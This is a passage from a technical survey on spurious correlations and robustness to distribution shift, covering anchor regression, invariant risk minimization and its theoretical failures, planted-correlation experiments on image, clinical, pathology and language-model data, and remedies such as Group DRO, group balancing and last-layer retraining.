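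Real shifts are seldom arbitrarily strong, and full protection costs accuracy when they are mild. Anchor regression makes this trade-off adjustable. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a variable A, the anchor, that drives differences within the training data and that none of the other variables affects. The hospital's identity could serve as one. Let r = Y − Xb be the residual of a linear predictor with coefficients b, and P_A r the part of it that A predicts linearly, which here is the average residual at each hospital. Anchor regression chooses b to minimize

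E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalizes predictors that systematically overestimate at one hospital and underestimate at another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the objective equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts that are in the same directions as those A produced in training and at most √γ times as strong.

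In their example, A is −1 or +1, a hidden variable H affects both X and Y, and

X = A + H + ε_X  and  Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

where H and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because X also carries information about H, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. If a new environment replaces A with a constant t, the mean squared errors are as follows.

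| Shift t | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 (as strong as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

The causal coefficient does better than the other two only when shifts are more than about 3.5 times as strong as those in training. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted H instead of X, the causal coefficient did worse than the other two at every strength. A shift in an unobserved cause breaks invariance itself, as in the example by Zuo and Wang.

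### Invariant risk minimization

ICP and anchor regression both start from covariates with a meaning of their own. A photograph consists of pixels, and no subset of pixels is a cause of the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed learning the stable features as well. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), trains a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w that makes predictions from them. With R_e as the average loss in environment e, the objective is

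minimize over Φ and w:  Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to:  w minimizes R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The problem has two levels. The inner one requires that no other classifier on the same features does better in any environment. The outer one picks the most accurate pair of features and classifier that meets this requirement. For the squared and logistic losses, the requirement means that the average label for a given feature value, E[Y | Φ(X)], is the same in every environment where that value occurs. This is weaker than ICP's condition, because the noise around the average may change between environments.

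Solving one optimization problem inside another is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty. The practical version, IRMv1, is

minimize over Φ:  Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · |∇_{w | w=1} R_e(w·Φ)|² ]

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy multiplier that stays at 1. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second measures how quickly the loss in environment e would change if every prediction were scaled slightly up or down. A classifier that relies on grass, for example, is overconfident in a country where fewer cows stand on grass and underconfident in a country where more do, so rescaling its output would lower the loss in both. The constant λ sets the balance between the terms, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

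Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with Y = X1 + ε and X2 = Y + η, where η has variance 1, while X1 and ε both have variance σ², equal to 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regression on both variables gives X2 a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, whereas regression on X1 alone gives a weight of 1 in both. ICP would reject even {X1}, because the residual variance doubles. For a predictor aX1 + bX2, the IRMv1 penalty is zero if

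σ²[(a + b)² + b² − (a + b) − b] + b² = 0

This can hold for two values of σ² only if b = 0, which leaves a = 0 or a = 1. Of these, a = 1, the causal predictor, has the lower training loss. Two environments would be enough even if Y had many such effects, because changing σ² alters Y's relationship to every one of them.

In general, more environments are needed. For a linear representation of rank r on d inputs, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all others if there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and they differ sufficiently. With d = 100 and r = 50, that means at least 53. They considered this count pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

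### Fewer environments than unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training environments IRM needs to exclude unstable features in a classification model. The label y is +1 or −1. Given y, the core features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c, and the d_e unstable features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e. Only μ_e and the variance of the unstable features depend on the environment. The analysis assumes unlimited data, a linear representation and a linear classifier. If the number of training environments E exceeds d_e, then under mild conditions every useful predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint does not use the unstable features. If E is at most d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, the best solution uses them.

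In a simple example, the scanners at two training hospitals each leave two marks, m1 and m2. The means of the marks for ill patients are (2, 1) at the first hospital and (1, 2) at the second. The core feature has mean 1, and all variances are 1. Neither mark is stable, but the combination s = (m1 + m2)/√2 has a mean of 2.12 for ill patients at both hospitals, so its relation to the label looks invariant.

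A classifier that uses the core feature alone is right 84% of the time, and one that adds s is right 99% of the time. Both satisfy the constraint, so IRM selects the second. At a new hospital with means (−2, −1), the second classifier is right 7% of the time, while the core feature alone is still right 84% of the time. A third training hospital with means (1, 1) would have exposed the problem, because s has a mean of 1.41 there. IRM can even drop the core feature with little loss of accuracy in training, where s alone is right 98% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever there are too few environments and the unstable features are informative enough. They expect images to have many more unstable features than a training set has environments.

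### Predictors that satisfy the penalty without being invariant

More environments do not help if the penalty itself is too weak. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied a model with two binary inputs, which can again stand for the shadow and the scanner mark. The shadow agrees with the label 90% of the time at every hospital. The mark disagrees with it at a rate β_e that depends on the hospital. Let the prediction be p when both inputs point to "ill" and q when the shadow points to "ill" but the mark to "well", with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. Under squared loss, the penalty is zero if

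(0.9p² + 0.1q² − 0.9p + 0.1q) + β_e (p − q)(1 − 0.8(p + q)) = 0

If two hospitals have different values of β_e, both parts must be zero, and the equation then holds for every possible hospital. One way is p = q, which ignores the mark and gives either the useless prediction 0 or the invariant prediction 0.8. The other is p + q = 1.25, which gives p ≈ 0.96 and q ≈ 0.29, or the reverse. These last two solutions depend on the mark but still incur no penalty, because the penalty only measures whether multiplying all predictions by one constant would reduce the loss. The full IRM requirement, which allows any function as the classifier, excludes them.

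With β_e at 0.2 and 0.25, IRMv1 with a very large λ selects p ≈ 0.96 and q ≈ 0.29, because that solution has the lowest training loss. At a hospital where β_e is 0.9, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. The sign of all three predictions follows the shadow, so they differ only in confidence. IRMv1 finds the invariant predictor when the shadow agrees with the label 75% of the time and the mark agrees with it 80% or 90% of the time. This is the case that motivated IRMv1, where the unstable feature is stronger in training. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits, where IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in the second setting but not in the first.

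The exact versions of the method are also fragile with finite samples. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the stable feature has an error rate of 25% and changed the rates slightly, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, as random sampling might. After they made similarly small changes to the unstable feature, the only solution with zero penalty was to predict 0 for every input. With a moderate λ, the method tolerates such noise, but there is no principled way to choose λ without data from the test environment.

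Even the full version of IRM can choose a poor predictor when several are invariant, because an invariant predictor's loss can still vary between environments. In one construction, two features predict the label equally well on average at any given value, but one of them takes its uninformative value more often in some environments. IRM picks the feature with the lower training loss. In this case, a poor choice raises the loss only slightly, from 0.47 to as much as 0.50.

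Kamath and colleagues also give a positive result for inputs that take finitely many values. If the environments depend on a parameter through an analytic function (a very smooth function whose behaviour in one region determines it everywhere), almost any two training environments are enough for full IRM to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. If the function is only continuous, even infinitely many environments may not be enough. This does not contradict the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because their Gaussian features take infinitely many values, and for such features the positive result requires a continuous range of training environments.

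### Nonlinear models

For neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks invariant in training but is not. It uses only the core features when the unstable ones are close to values typical of a training environment, and behaves like ERM everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all training examples fall in the region where it uses only the core features. With 100 unstable features and one choice of the size of that region, the predictor differs from the ideal invariant one on at most about four in a million training examples. Its penalty is therefore tiny, and an ordinary dataset would probably contain no example on which the two predictors differ.

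In a new environment whose mean lies far from all the training means, almost every example falls in the second region, so the predictor performs no better than ERM. If the unstable features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%, provided the training environments are similar enough for one ERM classifier to work reasonably well in each.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly on the IRMv1 objective, but not that gradient descent finds it. A network that learns simple rules might not find it. Still, the objective gives no reason to prefer the truly invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the argument to several alternatives, including a penalty on differences in loss between environments. They conclude that these methods are reliable only if the training environments roughly cover the possible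 ones, in which case ERM should do well too.

### What later methods require of the data

Ahuja, Wang and others later relaxed IRM's constraint. In their version, as Kamath and colleagues describe it, the gradients only have to be close to zero, which makes it possible to bound the number of examples needed. Ahuja's group also argued that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the environments' inputs overlap substantially.

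Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about the conditions that training environments must meet for any method to succeed. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the unstable features shift with the label in the same way in every training environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the stable ones. Its general guarantee requires enough environments for the shifts to satisfy a full-rank condition, although fewer can be enough if the unstable features vary in a simpler way.

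*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) lists three conditions that make the invariant set identifiable:

- leaving out a stable covariate must break invariance;
- adding an unstable one must introduce an association that differs between environments;
- unstable covariates must not exactly make up for a stable one that is missing.

In the ICP example above, a change in η alone violates the first condition, because Y has the same distribution in both environments even without conditioning on X1. A change in the variance of X1 alone violates the second condition.

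Meeting such conditions does not make the invariant set unique. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that any set containing all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects is invariant, so the direct causes are only the smallest such set. Even this requires two separate conditions on the environments. However, the method can be used with many covariates, because their number affects the difficulty of estimation only through a logarithmic term in an initial screening step.

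When several sets of covariates are invariant across the environments, a method can report all of them. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) does this by assigning a probability to each set. In simulations with two covariates and 200 examples per environment, two sets were invariant across the first two environments, and the method divided the probability between them. Adding a third environment left only one invariant set. In one case it was the larger set, so always choosing the smaller one would have been wrong.

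Other methods aim to speed up the search or weaken the assumptions about noise. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) treats the choice of covariates as an optimization problem. It assumes that the causal relation is the same in every environment while the relations among the other variables change. In its simulations with 2, 3, 5 and 10 environments, the errors in the coefficients shrank and the method found the right covariates more often as the number of environments grew. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) extends invariant estimation from averages to quantiles, such as the median, and requires the coefficients to be the same in every environment. It also describes a 2025 method by Gu, Fang and colleagues that runs faster because it imposes a stronger condition on the environments than earlier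 work did.

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) allows the amount of noise to differ between environments, which the original ICP does not. But within each environment, the expected squared error must be the same for high and low predictions. The function linking the causes to the outcome must also stay the same across environments, and the environments must differ enough to rule out other predictors that pass the same check.

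## Experiments with planted correlations

The theorems in the last two sections assume conditions that photographs and patient records may not meet. Researchers can keep much of the same control when testing real networks by planting a correlation between a feature and the label, then changing its strength between training and testing. If nothing else changes, the fall in accuracy shows how much the model relies on the feature.

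For a feature that either agrees or disagrees with the label, let A_match be the accuracy on examples where it agrees and A_mis the accuracy on the rest. When the agreement rate drops from γ to γ′, accuracy falls by

(γ − γ′)(A_match − A_mis)

The gap A_match − A_mis is the model's accuracy on examples where the planted feature matches the label, minus its accuracy on examples where it doesn't. The gap is zero for a model that ignores the feature and 100 points for one that always follows it. Some experimenters reverse the correlation at test time and others only remove it, so the same model's accuracy can fall by different amounts.

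### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test IRM. Each handwritten digit gets a preliminary label, 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9. The researchers flip a random 25% of these labels and tint each image red or green. Colour agrees with the final label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

Without the flipped labels, the shape of the digit alone would determine the label. The flips reduce the accuracy of predicting from shape to 75%, so colour predicts the label better in training.

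| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% | 94 points |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | 5 points |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% | 1 point |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

The last column divides the fall by 0.75, the difference between the average agreement rate in training (85%) and the rate in testing (10%). The column slightly overstates the gap for ERM because the network must have memorized some of its training images. Its training accuracy is above 85%, which no predictor can be expected to exceed on fresh images from the training environments.

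IRM's accuracy comes within about six points of that of the greyscale network, which gets no colour information. But the task favours IRM. When Kamath and colleagues made shape more predictive than colour, IRM no longer had a clear advantage.

### Waterbirds and Spawrious

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes, bamboo forests or broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, water or land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of images for each combination of class and background.

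| Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The test set divides each class evenly between the backgrounds, so the rare groups have enough images for a reliable estimate. Average accuracy still weights the groups by their share of the training data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained a network by ERM until it fit every training image, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. After a single pass through the training data, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. This fits the analysis of gradient descent, in which a network learns the spurious feature first and the exceptions later. A Waterbirds score therefore depends on when training stops.

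Waterbirds also has imbalanced classes, since only 23% of its training images show waterbirds. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty. Their benchmark has equal numbers of four dog breeds on six kinds of background. They produced its 152,064 images with a text-to-image model and used a captioning model to discard pictures without a visible dog.

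In the one-to-one versions of Spawrious, each breed has its own background. For example, 97% of the Labradors in one training environment and 87% in the other stand in snow, and the rest stand on a beach. In the test images, the dachshunds stand in snow. In the many-to-many versions, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. In training, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only on dirt and in the jungle, and Labradors and corgis only in snow and on the beach. The test images then swap the two pairs of backgrounds.

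Methods that look for invariance can detect that the one-to-one correlation is unstable because it changes from 97% to 87% between training environments. They can't do the same in the many-to-many versions. There, the link between a pair of breeds and a pair of backgrounds is perfect in both environments, so the training data doesn't show that it is spurious.

All the methods Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98–99% on fresh data like the training data. On the hard versions, ERM with a standard 50-layer network scored 71.3% (one-to-one) and 58.7% (many-to-many), where guessing would give 25%. Averaged over all six versions, ERM scored 70.2% and IRM 71.9%. CORAL, which penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the features, scored 77.5%. MMD-AAE, which also aligns features, had the best average of all with a smaller network but only matched ERM with the larger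 one. Lynch and colleagues chose the final combinations of breeds and backgrounds based on ERM's performance on them, which may exaggerate the advantage of the other methods.

### Patient records

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, planted correlations in the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in hospital. They used data from three US regions for training and data from the South for testing. Before any planting, ERM had an AUC of 0.879 in the South, as good as models trained with southern data, so the natural differences between these regions did not measurably reduce performance.

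The researchers then added an artificial feature, a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. In the most extreme version, they flipped 0%, 10% and 20% of the values in the three training regions and 90% in the South. They compared ERM with seven remedies of the time, including IRM and CORAL.

| Average flip rate in training | AUC of ERM | AUC of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
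| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

The remedies had a clear advantage only when the correlation was extreme, and even then the best of them did worse than guessing. The choice of validation data, which developers use to pick a model's settings, mattered more. When settings were chosen on a separate group of hospitals where the flip rate was 50%, ERM reached 0.678 in the extreme case and the best remedy reached 0.733. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz on Colored MNIST, where most of the remedies' gains vanished when developers could not use the test environment to choose settings.

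In another experiment, they discarded patients so that 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women in the Midwest had died, compared with 10% and 50% in the South. ERM had an AUC of 0.652 with the patient's sex as an input and 0.766 without it. The best remedy reached 0.657 and 0.782, so leaving out sex helped far more than any remedy. All of these methods date from 2021 or earlier.

### Hospital traces in pathology models

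In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues increased a planted correlation step by step to study pathology foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images. A digital slide is too large to process whole, so the foundation model turns each small patch into numerical features, and a second network, the aggregator, combines these features into one diagnosis. The features can also contain information about the hospital, because laboratories process, stain and scan tissue differently.

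The experiment covers six foundation models, two aggregators (ABMIL and TransMIL) and four datasets, which makes 48 configurations. One dataset contains skin tumours, two contain breast cancer and one contains lung cancer. Each has two classes and slides from two hospitals. The researchers measured the association between class and hospital with Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / (M · min(|Y| − 1, |H| − 1)) ),  where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

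M is the number of training slides, and |Y| and |H| are the numbers of classes and hospitals. The sum runs over every pair of a class and a hospital, where O is the number of slides in the pair and E is the number expected if class and hospital were independent. Suppose one hospital supplies 75 slides of the first class and 25 of the second, and another supplies 25 of the first and 75 of the second. Every E is 50, so χ² = 4 × 25²/50 = 50 and V = √(50/200) = 0.5. With equal totals like these, V = 2γ − 1, where γ is the agreement rate. The scanner mark from the first section has γ = 0.95, so its V is 0.9.

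Carretero and colleagues built training sets with V at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all with the same number of slides, and tested every model on slides with V = 0. They repeated each setting with ten random training samples in each of five splits of the data. At V = 1, each class comes from only one hospital, so the training labels don't show whether a feature is a sign of disease or of the hospital. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same extreme setting with another set of tumour slides.

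Across models and datasets, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) fell as V grew. The researchers summarized each curve of balanced accuracy against V by the area under it, which they call the AUCC. Because V runs from 0 to 1, the AUCC is roughly the average balanced accuracy over all levels of association. The table gives the AUCC averaged over the four datasets, with and without a correction called ComBat.

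| Foundation model | ABMIL | ABMIL with ComBat | TransMIL | TransMIL with ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.00 | 83.99 | 81.40 | 81.73 |
| KEEP | 76.45 | 74.42 | 78.83 | 77.61 |
| Virchow2 | 72.18 | 70.63 | 70.50 | 70.46 |
| UNI2 | 71.85 | 70.67 | 70.31 | 69.83 |
| H-optimus-1 | 67.67 | 66.69 | 67.00 | 67.01 |
| Kaiko | 67.27 | 67.11 | 65.29 | 66.03 |

The AUCC reflects both robustness and overall performance, so a model that stays at 80% throughout scores the same as one that falls steadily from 95% to 65%. However, a separate analysis of the features agrees with the AUCC results. Slides from the same hospital clustered least in the features of CONCH and KEEP and most in those of Kaiko, followed by H-optimus-1. CONCH and KEEP also stayed accurate at high V on one of the breast cancer datasets, where most other configurations deteriorated. They are the only two of the six models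 trained on text as well as images, which may have helped, but six models are too few to establish the cause. The choice of aggregator mattered less than the choice of model. ABMIL did better with five of the six models, and its average advantage across all six was 1.18 points.

ComBat estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the features, then removes these effects. It lowered the AUCC in 34 of the 48 configurations and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. Nine of the 14 improvements came from one breast cancer dataset, CAMELYON16, where the largest was 7.84 points. On the other breast cancer dataset, TCGA-BRCA, ComBat lowered the AUCC in 11 of 12 configurations, by up to 8.48 points. Carretero and colleagues suggest that ComBat can remove useful information along with the hospital effects. This is a particular risk when class and hospital are associated, because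 part of the difference between hospitals is then a difference in disease. The results cover only two-class tasks with two hospitals, and enforcing a given V limited the number of slides available for training.

### Language models

Text experiments show a similar decline. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) uses the standard task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. It adds a prefix to training examples that names the correct label with probability p and a random label otherwise. In testing, the prefix is always random. The accuracy of ERM fell from 80.1% at p = 0.2 to 55.9% at p = 0.8, while a method that blends the internal representations of majority and minority examples kept 72.9%. In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), explicit shortcuts cut the performance of misinformation detectors by about 80% on average,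 while implicit ones had little effect.

Larger models do not necessarily rely less on planted correlations. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact, such as the country of a place, its own sentence structure. The models completed 92–94% of the facts correctly in the usual structure but only 40–51% in a structure that belonged to another type of fact, and the largest model did worst. When they kept the structure but replaced words with their antonyms, accuracy stayed at 90–93%, even though the sentence no longer expressed the same relation.

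Accuracy can understate reliance on a shortcut. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions where option C was correct 75% of the time. Accuracy on validation questions fell only slightly, but the share of wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to about 70%. A fall in accuracy can have other causes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticizes a benchmark of animals on unusual backgrounds because errors on it may come from confusing similar classes. The paper instead varies the background and other visual factors one at a time.

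Two of the experiments test remedies for a known shortcut. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on reviews in which mentions of ambiance were correlated with high ratings, then tested it on reviews with the correlation reversed. Instructing the model during training to rely on ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named an unrelated concept worked much worse.

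*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained model unchanged. A second model rewrites each input once for every value of the shortcut, and the classifier's predictions are averaged over these versions. For example, a biography is written once with male names and pronouns and once with female ones. If the core content and the shortcut are independent given the label, each prediction's log-odds are the correct log-odds plus a term that depends only on the shortcut.

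In the scanner example, the classifier gives a patient with the shadow a 98.7% probability of illness if the mark is "ill" and 17.4% if it is "well". Averaging these with equal weights gives 58%, which is on the right side of 50% but too low, since the correct probability from the shadow alone is 80%. Weights of 0.77 and 0.23, the frequencies of the two marks among training patients with the shadow, give exactly 80%. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights always ranks examples as well as the ideal predictor does. The ideal weights depend on the training data, but under further assumptions the language model's own probabilities for the rewritten texts provide them. In tests with six language models on two benchmarks, a procedure that chooses between the two kinds of weights often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data.

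### Detecting guesses

A planted correlation can make it harder to tell when a model is guessing. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people with attributes such as birth city and employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained language models on half of the people, then asked the models about people they had not seen in training.

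When ρ was 0, some detectors could tell invented answers from remembered ones, using either the model's confidence or its internal activations. These detectors became much less accurate as ρ rose towards 0.9. When the correlation is strong, a model can answer confidently from the surname alone, so its confidence no longer shows whether it remembered the answer or invented it. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about people they didn't know also worked less well as ρ grew, and the models recalled fewer facts about people they did know. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters all showed this decline.

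### Correlations found in vision-language models

Researchers cannot control the training correlations of a model pretrained on billions of web images, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, planted features only at test time. They collected 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human annotators selected the errors that a spurious feature could explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each error, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 correlations for which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the feature.

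None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the 124 original questions, where guessing would give 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored 64–85%. The original questions were chosen from GPT-4o's errors, which explains part of this gap, particularly for GPT-4o. On the generated images with the spurious feature, the best model scored 51.5%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current ones.

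Fine-tuning on images generated for some of the correlations improved accuracy on others. One version of Llama rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on original questions about correlations it had not trained on, but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues infer that models owe some of their ordinary accuracy to shortcuts. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the model a new shortcut, which is to reject the answer that the most conspicuous feature suggests, since that answer was usually wrong in the generated images. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) used a text-only model to reason and to ask a vision model short factual questions. This raised SpuriVerse scores by 16.3% with one vision model and 6.8% with another, and results on two other benchmarks remained competitive.

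### How strong the correlations are in practice

Planted correlations cannot show how often such correlations arise in practice, or how often they later weaken or reverse. The correlations that experimenters plant are strong, with a Cramér's V of 0.6 and 0.8 in the two training environments of Colored MNIST and about 0.87 in Waterbirds. Before Carretero and colleagues resampled the four pathology datasets, the slide counts gave values between 0.03 and 0.07. The association was stronger in the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, where pneumonia rates of 34% and 1% in the two hospital systems would give a V of about 0.43 if both had supplied equally many images.

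When Wang and colleagues turned from fictional people to questions about real facts, they could not measure the correlations in the training data of models such as GPT-5. Instead, they measured the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the subject of a question and those that mention the model's answer. Models were more confident when the overlap was larger, and in the group with the most overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance at spotting wrong answers. However, names also appear together because a true fact connects them, so the overlap is only a rough measure of spurious correlation.

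## Trials of remedies when the spurious feature is known or can be inferred

A developer who knows which feature is spurious can sort the training examples into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and train the model to do well on every group. Sorting takes a lot of work because someone has to label the background of each photograph as well as the bird. Some remedies need group labels for the whole training set, some need them only for a small extra set, and others try to infer the groups.

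Most trials use Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The rarest group makes up about 1% of the training images in each dataset. In CelebA, this group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average loss of ERM with the loss on the worst group. If R_g(θ) is the average training loss of model θ on group g, the objective is

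minimize over θ:  max_g R_g(θ)

As with worst-group accuracy, the guarantee extends to every mixture of the groups.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues optimize this by giving each group a weight q_g, with all weights summing to 1. The algorithm alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and taking a gradient step on the weighted loss. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, write the update of the weights as

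q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_g′ q_g′ exp(η L_g′)

where L_g is the group's current loss and η is a step size. Suppose that four groups start with equal weights, and that one has a loss of 1.2 while the others have losses of 0.2. With η = 0.01, the weight of the worst group grows by about 1% per step relative to the others. If the losses stayed the same, its share would rise from 25% to 48% in 100 steps. In practice its loss falls as the model improves on it, and its share shrinks again once its loss is below those of the other groups.

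The Group DRO objective achieves little if the network is large enough to fit every training example, because all the group losses are then close to zero and reweighting the groups has almost no effect. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where ERM and Group DRO both fit the training images almost perfectly and both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in testing.

They then strengthened the penalty on the squared weights of the network, by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, so that no network could fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, the ERM network fit the smallest groups poorly, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. In testing, worst-group accuracy was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for Group DRO. On CelebA, Group DRO reached 86.7%. Stopping training early had a similar effect, with Group DRO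 reaching 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

Even with a strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore still prioritizes the small group when the two groups' losses are equal. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

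### Balancing the groups

A simpler way to use group labels is to balance the groups, either by sampling small groups more often (reweighting) or by discarding examples from large groups (subsampling). In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared both with Group DRO, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method. On Waterbirds, subsampling reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst group, even though it leaves only 224 images, and Group DRO reached 87.1%. On CelebA, subsampling reached 85.6% and Group DRO 86.9%. These differences are within the variation between runs, and subsampling trained about seven times faster.

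Reweighting did nearly as well, at 87.6% and 84.3%, but it needs strong regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, reweighting lost an average of 12 points across four datasets, Group DRO lost 10.3, and subsampling lost 1.5. This agrees with the max-margin analysis, in which discarding examples changes the final classifier but reweighting them does not.

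Balancing did much worse than Group DRO on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" are associated with the label "contradiction". Group DRO scored 78.0%, reweighting 69.6% and subsampling 68.9%. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of these words, so the shortcut does not help with most of the data, yet subsampling discards 96% of the pairs to remove it. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that Group DRO does better because it can adjust more flexibly to a mild correlation.

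Sagawa, Koh and colleagues proved that some set of fixed weights leads to the Group DRO solution when the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters. The loss is not convex for neural networks, and the researchers constructed an example in which no fixed weights lead to that solution.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs far fewer group labels than Group DRO. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network by ERM on the ordinary training data. They then replace only its last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on a small subset of the validation data with equally many examples from each group, and average the weights from ten such random subsets. DFR reached 92.9% on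 Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as Group DRO with group labels for every training image.

Since DFR does not change the features, its success implies that ERM had already learned the core ones. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. They trained one network on a version of Waterbirds with no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds.

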